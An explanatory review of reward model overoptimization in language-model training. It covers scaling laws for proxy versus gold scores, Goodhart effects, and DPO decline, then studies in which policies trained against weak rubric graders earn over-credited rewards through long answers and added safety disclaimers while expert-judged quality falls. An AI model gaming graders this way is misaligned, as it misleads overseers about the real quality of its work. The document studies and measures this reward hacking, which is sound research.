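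In this experiment, that kind of error counts as truth. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary of the work, leogao distinguished three places where a reward can go wrong: the reward model may not fit its data, it may fail on new kinds of output, and the data may not reflect what people actually want. The synthetic setup covers only the first two. The paper also warns that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human judges. Like the two preference models of Bai and colleagues, the gold model and a proxy could share a mistake without their scores diverging.

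### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Optimizing against larger proxies produced higher gold scores that declined more slowly. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of *a* for all proxy sizes, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a coefficient by about the same amount. They were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

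More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. The researchers ran four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons to check whether those proxies had trained for too few steps, but the gold score didn't change. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, did substantially better. The validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes and 0.655 with 8,000 comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to pass the threshold, although the authors mention other internal results that contradict this.

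Policy size made little difference to the gap. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

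KL distance is a poor way to compare the two optimization methods because PPO used far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same change in score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher gold score.

In this experiment, the KL penalty had no measurable benefit over early stopping. At a given KL distance, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalized policies had higher proxy scores and so a larger gap. When readers of the forum post asked why, leogao guessed that, because penalized runs take many more steps to cover the same distance, the policy may exploit the proxy in some further way during the extra steps. He was less confident in this result than in the others. It reappeared in other environments but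 not with all training settings.

### Why random error predicts a gap but no fall

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing the responses with the highest proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for high noise, so the chosen responses are worse than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues call this *regressional Goodhart*, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure fails once it becomes a target.

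Let *X* be the gold score and *Z* the noise, independent of each other and both normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score *p* = *X* + *Z*, the expected gold score is

$$E[X\mid p]=E[X]+\big(p-E[X]-E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. If noise and quality vary equally and both average zero, the fraction is one half. Responses with a proxy score of 2 then have an expected gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an expected gold score of 2. The gap doubles from 1 to 2, but the expected gold score also rises. Because the fraction is positive, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, and a noisier proxy only makes the gains smaller.

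The gold scores in the experiment did fall, so either the noise had a distribution that breaks the formula's assumptions or the proxy's errors depended on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data and the link between proxy and gold score weakens. They give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after it has stopped helping. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

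They interpret *a* as reflecting the loss to random noise and *b* as reflecting failures on unfamiliar responses, which would explain why *b* shrinks as proxies grow and become more robust. A reader of the forum post doubted that the two effects separate so cleanly, and leogao agreed that the boundary is blurry, apart from the pure noise in the formula.

The split does lead to a prediction about collecting new labels during training. Suppose developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

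$$b\,d\log k$$

New labels therefore reduce the loss that *b* measures but not the loss from noise. With the invented values above, covering the 4.48 units of distance in two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score from 1.79 to 3.03. Each further doubling of *k* would add another 1.24, so each round would add less than the one before.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes such repeated rounds, again with a reward model as the gold judge. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the improvements shrank in later rounds. The direction matches the prediction, but the results don't test the formula itself, because the policy returned to its starting point before every round and the distances did not accumulate.

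### Decline without a separate grader

Some training methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), do without a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Its implicit reward for a response is high if the trained policy is much more likely to write it than the starting policy was. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) asked whether quality still falls without a separate grader to exploit.

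In one study, researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven settings of the parameter that controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. The gold score was each policy's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Policies with loose limits often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Some later runs against rubric graders show the same rise and fall.

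The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the general pattern of rise and fall is better established than either exact formula.

Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The results don't necessarily conflict, because in DPO the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

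DPO doesn't use its implicit reward to score new samples during training, so an explanation based on a fixed grader meeting unfamiliar text doesn't quite fit. Rafailov and colleagues instead point to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset prefers A to B once and B to A once. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that writes each of them half the time minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always writes C, which nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses, so training can shift probability to bad ones.

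Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs wouldn't have predicted the decline either. For DPO and SLiC, that accuracy had little or no correlation with the resulting policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they looked for the *n* at which best-of-*n* gave the highest gold score.

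That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A curve in log *M* accounted for 99.0%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant for that proxy, but it was for the larger ones. A curve proportional to *M* fit poorly, at 57.1%. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

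Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons mentions at most 2*M* responses and reveals nothing about the others. The best of *m* normal draws lies, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. With *K* for the KL distance the policy may move and *p* for the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

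$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase with 500 times as many labels. The formula also suggests that optimization should stop at a KL distance that grows with log(*pM*), since going further brings no additional guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

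However, the theory describes a ceiling, so it is consistent with a gold score that levels off as well as one that falls. In the proof, the proxy and the gold judge have the same average score on whatever the policy selects, so there is no gap between them. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues only chose or reweighted responses from a fixed model. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

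### Covariate shift and agreement on single pairs

The policy's later outputs differ from the data the reward model was trained on. This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a case of covariate shift.

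They argue that more data from the starting policy can't fully solve the problem. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can be accurate there and badly wrong further along, and adding more points from the same stretch won't fix that. Similarly, a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit them best where it has data. Once the policy has moved away from that data, different weights would fit better, and training with the old ones can move the policy in the wrong direction.

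Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. If *π*₁ is the starting policy and *π*<sub>i</sub> the current one, a comparison between a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w)\,\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. This weighting requires no new labels.

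The authors first tried the method on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and a formula gives its true reward. They measured how often the reward model correctly ranked pairs of the current policy's actions. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with the weights made the reward model accurate near the new policy again. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible.

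The language-model results include gold scores and win rates but not this agreement rate. On Reddit summaries, an 8-billion-parameter reward model serving as the gold judge preferred the output of a 1-billion-parameter policy to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and final judge, the win rates were 57.0% and 70.4%.

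It's less clear that correcting the reward model caused the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its latest version in each round, instead of near the original. In a separate test with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also had to damp the weights heavily to keep them stable. With their settings, a pair's weight can never rise more than about 0.2% above normal, although it can fall further for pairs that the policy has become very unlikely to write. The language-model results are compatible with covariate shift causing the decline, but the toy problem shows it far more directly.

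Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured agreement more directly on language models in *D2PO*. They kept a reward model fixed, sampled pairs of responses from the policy as it trained, and counted how often the reward model and the gold judge picked the same response. This measures agreement on individual pairs, which average proxy and gold scores don't show. In four of their tasks, the gold judge was an exact formula. In one of these, the policy earned a point for each of 30 common words it included in a short text.

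Agreement generally fell during training, even though the reward model was trained on 50,000 comparisons. It fell most on the word task and on a task that required step-by-step arithmetic, and at some points it was close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet on all four tasks, policies trained against these fixed reward models finished with higher gold scores than policies trained with ordinary DPO on the same comparisons. So a grader can improve a policy before losing most of its ability to rank the current policy's responses.

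Closer pairs could again explain part of the drop, as with the summaries Stiennon and colleagues tested. Singhal and colleagues partly addressed this in other runs, where they updated the reward model with new gold labels as the policy changed and compared it with the original on the same responses. The updated model stayed better than chance and sometimes improved, while the original often did worse. So the pairs still contained differences a reward model could learn to detect. In a more realistic chat task, with another reward model as the gold judge, updating helped less.

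*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies policies trained against language-model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Judges that were more accurate on fixed comparisons did not reliably provide better reward. Policies trained against judges that gave only a verdict usually reached a higher peak gold score than policies trained against judges that reasoned before answering.

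## How much do rubric graders over-credit as training goes on?

A rubric grader gives a verdict on every criterion, unlike a reward model, so a better judge can find exactly where it overrated a response. Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. checked graders this way throughout training. In each study, a grader and a stronger gold judge scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in their scores comes from their verdicts. All the gold judges were language models, not human experts.

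### Grader errors before training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts. To choose graders, they had seven candidate models grade the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain, then compared the verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the strong one. The table also includes the least accurate candidate.

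| Grader | Domain | Agreement | Over-credited | Under-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the error rates are shares of all criteria. All seven candidates over-credited more often than they under-credited in both domains. Each panel member matched the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so the strong grader came fairly close to the agreement within the panel.

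### Errors among newly credited criteria

The researchers then ran four training runs, one for each combination of domain and grader, with otherwise identical settings. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and both the grader and the panel judged its responses. To separate what training was adding from what the policy could already do, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. They calculated it in three steps:

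1. Find the criteria that the grader credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one.
2. Among these, find the criteria that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

In symbols, the rate at checkpoint *t* is

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, *w* is a criterion's weight, *N<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the grader has newly credited it, and *J<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two of them reject the second, and all accept the third. The rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%, because a split vote doesn't count as an error. The panel's own score for a response is strict in the other direction,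 since it includes a criterion only if all three members accept it.

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak grader with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies got higher scores from the panel, but the grader's scores ended up similar for all three sizes.

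Before training, GPT-4o-mini over-credited only 10.3% of medical criteria, but 39% of the first new credits were wrong. The earlier figure is lower because the untrained policy met few criteria, so the grader and the panel agreed that most deserved no credit. Those cases raise overall agreement but don't count toward the exploitation rate.

The policies trained against the weak grader did improve at first, as the panel's scores show. The researchers also tested the two medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Figures in the next table are percentages of the maximum score.

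| Training step | Panel score, medicine, weak grader | Panel score, science, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

As scored by the panel, the policies trained with the weak grader stopped improving about halfway through training and then lost at most 2 points. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had fallen 1.5 points by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% when calculated from their published scores. They trained only one policy per setting, so a decline of this size could be partly due to chance. The final difference between the two graders is larger,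 at almost 4 points.

### Flickering verdicts and the exploitation rate

The exploitation rate can count a criterion as newly credited even when the policy has learned nothing. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint and may include or omit a point by chance, and the grader may give different verdicts on the same text. The calculation counts each of these chance changes from no to yes as a new credit, but subtracts nothing when the verdict changes back.

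Flicker accounts for a small share of new credits early in training, when real learning produces many, and for most of them once learning slows. If flickering credits are wrong more often than learned ones, the rate then rises even though the grader has become no worse. The following invented numbers show the effect on a test set of 1,000 equally weighted criteria. Between one checkpoint and the next, 60 criteria gain credit through flicker and 60 similar ones lose it, so flicker leaves overall agreement unchanged.

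| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| New credits from learning | 120 | 12 |
| Of these, rejected by the panel | 30 | 3 |
| New credits from flicker | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, rejected by the panel | 45 | 45 |
| Exploitation rate | 42% | 67% |
| Fall in overall agreement (points) | 3.0 | 0.3 |

In both periods, the panel rejects a quarter of the learned credits and three-quarters of the flickering ones. Yet the exploitation rate rises from 42% to 67%, similar to the rise in the real medical run. Overall agreement falls ten times faster in the early period, when the exploitation rate is lower.

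Graders can change their verdicts when they grade identical text repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini choose between the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.3% of its choices differed from its most frequent choice for that task. The pairs were deliberately close, so this is probably a harder test than a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded criteria for software patches five times each. Its verdicts varied on 2% of the criteria written by a strong model and 9% of those written by a weaker one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a spot check in which two runs of one judge agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts. A second judge changed about 3% of its verdicts over five runs on a set of chemistry answers, always on cases where it had been close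 to undecided.

The published totals suggest a great deal of flicker during training, with criteria repeatedly gaining and losing wrong credit, though this is an inference and not one of the study's findings. Mahmoud and colleagues count 53,447 wrong credits over the four runs, about seven times as many under the weak grader as under the strong one. That puts roughly 47,000 in the two weak-grader runs. The rubrics average about 26 criteria, so 300 prompts contain about 7,800. If the count includes only new credits, as the paper's definition implies, each criterion gained a wrong credit about three times per weak-grader run on average, and it must have lost the credit each time before gaining it again. However, the paper's appendix describes these cases without requiring the credit to be new, and on that reading the total is not evidence of flicker.

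Flicker is unlikely to explain the whole rise. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, so over-crediting almost certainly grew as a share of all criteria. The exploitation rate also stayed flat under the strong grader, even though that policy's progress on HealthBench slowed too. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a more accurate grader may flicker less and be right more often when it does. The exploitation rate doesn't measure how far agreement fell, and a 26-point rise in the rate doesn't imply a 26-point drop in agreement. The panel judged every criterion at every checkpoint, so the researchers could calculate overall agreement without further grading.

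### Two judges on unfamiliar rubrics

Yang and colleagues tracked all credited criteria, not only new ones. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested them on prompts and rubrics not used in training. They used the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench-Hard for medicine and 368 prompts from ResearchQA for science. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses every 20 training steps.

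In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, mostly because the grader's score rose. The gold score ended only about 3 points below its peak. In science, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

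All three policy sizes showed a decline. Apart from the peak, the figures below are averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent or percentage points. The last column is the grader's score on the training prompts.

| Policy | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Over-credited criteria | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 96.9 |
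| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 97.2 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.7 |

On the training prompts, the grader gave every policy more than 92% of the available reward. The smaller policies satisfied fewer criteria according to the gold judge, but the grader's scores barely reflected this. At step 600, the grader credited both the 8B and 4B medical policies with 87.7% of criteria, while the gold judge credited them with 48.7% and 43.4%. In science, the grader reversed the gold judge's ranking, crediting the 4B policy with 92.2% of criteria and the 8B policy with 89.5%, compared with 38.1% and 46.0% from the gold judge.

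The science results differ sharply from those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel scores in science leveled off with almost no decline. Both groups used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and took their training rubrics from RubricHub. Mahmoud's group also tested on RubricHub rubrics, while Yang's group tested on a different benchmark. The policies, learning rates and gold judges differed too, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

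Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence in a third study. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while the scores from a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's age isn't the only reason for the divergence. Fan and Yoon trained one policy per setting and published these results as curves, without a table of agreement rates.

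### From over-crediting to overall agreement

Yang and colleagues measure over-crediting as a share of all criteria, not just those the grader credited. At step 600 of the 8B medical run, the grader credited 87.7% of all criteria, made up of 46.2% of all criteria that were confirmed and 41.5% that were over-credited. This means 47% of the grader's credits were wrong.

Subtracting both kinds of error from 100% gives the agreement rate, which Yang and colleagues don't report. The rate covers criteria with positive weight and counts each one equally.

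| Policy at step 600 | Over-credited | Under-credited | Derived agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 41.5% | 2.5% | 56% |
| Medicine, 4B | 46.9% | 2.6% | 51% |
| Science, 8B | 43.4% | 0.1% | 57% |
| Science, 4B | 54.1% | 0.0% | 46% |

These agreement rates are low for a yes-or-no verdict. In the 8B medical run, a grader that credited every criterion would have agreed with the gold judge 49% of the time, only 7 points less than GPT-4o-mini did. In the 4B science run, a grader that rejected every criterion would have agreed 62% of the time, 16 points more than GPT-4o-mini did.

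Training did not cause all of this disagreement. When the medical gap was still 29 points, agreement could not have been much above 71%, so it probably fell by no more than about 15 points to reach 56%. This is a rough estimate, because the gap is calculated from weighted scores that include penalties and the agreement rate is not. GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud's panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but comparing that figure with 56% would exaggerate the effect of training, because the earlier test used different rubrics, a different policy and a different gold standard.

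### Why almost all the errors are over-credits

Under-crediting did not exceed 3.1% in any run that Yang and colleagues broke down by criterion, including those with their proposed remedy. This is partly because a grader that credits 88% of criteria can be too strict only on the other 12%. But the grader's refusals were also more reliable than its credits. In the 8B medical run, the gold judge overturned about 20% of the refusals and 47% of the credits. In the 8B science run, it overturned about 1% of the refusals and 48% of the credits.

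Training itself can shift the grader's errors toward over-crediting. When the grader wrongly credits an answer, the reward leads the policy to produce more text like it. Answers that the grader wrongly marks down tend to disappear, because training rewards the policy for rephrasing them in ways the grader accepts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures over-crediting before and after training in three separately trained policies. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded its answers against about 8,000 physician-written criteria that were not used in training. They compared Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the training grader, with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before training, Doubao-lite credited 27.5% of the criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After training, it credited 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1% for the three policies. The small spread makes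 it unlikely that the increase was specific to one run, which neither Mahmoud's nor Yang's group could show. However, Doubao-lite did not supply the training reward, so these figures measure an error shared within a model family, not the training grader's own error rate.

The average scores in that study also imply that under-crediting was rare. Doubao-lite scored the untrained model 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and the trained policies 44 points higher. These gaps are nearly as large as the over-credited shares, so under-crediting can account for only a few points. Both judges' scores fell during training, but Doubao-lite's fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8, compared with 54.1 to 26.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

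The same kind of error appears when the gold standard is an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), researchers trained small policies against a judge that graded their answers, then tested them on 200 held-out problems. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%. Accuracy did not detectably rise in any setting, and under the weakest judge, one policy's accuracy fell to 2%. These results are based on each policy's most likely answer to each problem. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead, two of the policies had gained 13 and 23 points in accuracy by step 50.

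To find out what the graders were responding to, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything needed to satisfy a given criterion. The other removed only generic statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases after the first edit and 93.1% after the second. GPT-5.4-mini, the newer grader, was more sensitive to the missing content but still gave credit in 69.8% of cases after the first edit, compared with 95.0% after the second. Some of the credit given after the first edit may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 left part of the required content in place.

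Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that rubric judges "fail mostly by accepting", whereas rules that match an answer against a key fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. They cite a mathematics reward model that also erred towards rejection, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric makes over-crediting worse, because training keeps reinforcing an empty formula if the grader credits it every time. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly ignores some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, each time a prompt comes up. All 16 responses to the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The grader and its instructions don't change, and the tests still use the full rubric.

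Dropping criteria at random does not, on average, change their relative influence. It adds noise, and most of that noise falls on responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the number of points by which criterion *k* lifts a response above its group's average, and let *f* be the chance of dropping a criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead has

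$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k c_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 6 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 6 because of six criteria worth one point each. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both still lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 points for the first response and about 1.2 for the second. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion therefore varies much more than the reward for a broadly better answer.

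In science, 50% dropout raised the 8B policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% and cut over-crediting from 37.3% to 29.5%. The peak score was only slightly higher than without dropout, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The score still fell by a large amount, 16.4 points compared with 21.5 without dropout. All six science runs with dropout scored higher than the corresponding runs without it, by 2 to 7 points. In an extended comparison of the 8B policies, the advantage lasted for two full passes through the training data.

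The medical results are less convincing. At 8B, 50% dropout raised the gold score by 2 points and lowered over-crediting by about 3. But when the researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout, its gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Differences of 1 or 2 points between single medical runs could therefore be chance, and so could the finding that 60% dropout did slightly worse than none.

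In the science runs, the amount of over-crediting seems to depend on more than the grader's accuracy. Every run used the same grader and rubrics, but the policies exploited the grader's errors to different degrees. Slower learning probably doesn't explain this, because the dropout policies earned about the same training reward on the full rubric. When Yang and colleagues compared the 8B science policies at the same level of over-crediting, 35%, the one trained with dropout had the higher gold score, 52.5% against 50.8%.

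A variant called Block Dropout tests the idea of a fixed target more directly. Many rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words, so a trick can still earn credit after one version is dropped. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them as a unit, which removes the whole requirement half the time. In science, this raised the gold score by a further 1.5 to 2.2 points at all three policy sizes and reduced over-crediting by 1.7 to 2.7 points. It also removes more of the variation in reward than ordinary dropout at the same rate, so the extra noise may account for some of the improvement. Yang and colleagues present their account of the mechanism as an unproven intuition.

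## Can the score and expert judgment part ways when the rubric is applied correctly?

An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be poor. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so a grader that awards full marks has applied it correctly. A stronger judge using the same rubric will agree with the grader, so the problem shows up only when someone judges the answer by other criteria or without a rubric.

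### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this check on the medical policy they had trained against their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models compared the final checkpoint with the untrained policy on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

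Leaving out ties, the panel's majority vote with the rubric matched its majority vote without it on only 120 of 432 prompts. In 304 of the 312 disagreements, the panel chose the trained policy's response when using the rubric and the untrained policy's response when not using it. The strong grader still made some errors during training, but they can't explain this result, because the panel also favored the trained policy when it applied the rubric itself.

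In the rubric-free comparison, each model rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then gave an overall rating. The table shows the averages.

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
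| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three models lowered their overall rating, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. However, their instructions made conciseness one of the five dimensions and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. A reader who wanted an exhaustive reference text might have rated these answers differently.

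The instructions also scored factual correctness by the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. A response with one or two minor errors earned a 5, and one with five or more false claims earned a 1. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts across checkpoints, responses that met more of the criteria for including content tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was no higher. Factual correctness scores may therefore have fallen because the policy made more claims, and so more mistakes.

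Training with a stronger grader reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science policy trained with the strong grader, which came closest to matching the untrained policy, won only 37.6% of their rubric-free comparisons.

### What the rubrics pay for

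Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics required too much content and penalized too few faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require a fault to be absent, or the content to be correct, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
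|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
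| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. With these weights, the policy gained about 13 points out of 100 by improving on presence criteria. If it had then failed every absence criterion, it would have lost less than 5 points.

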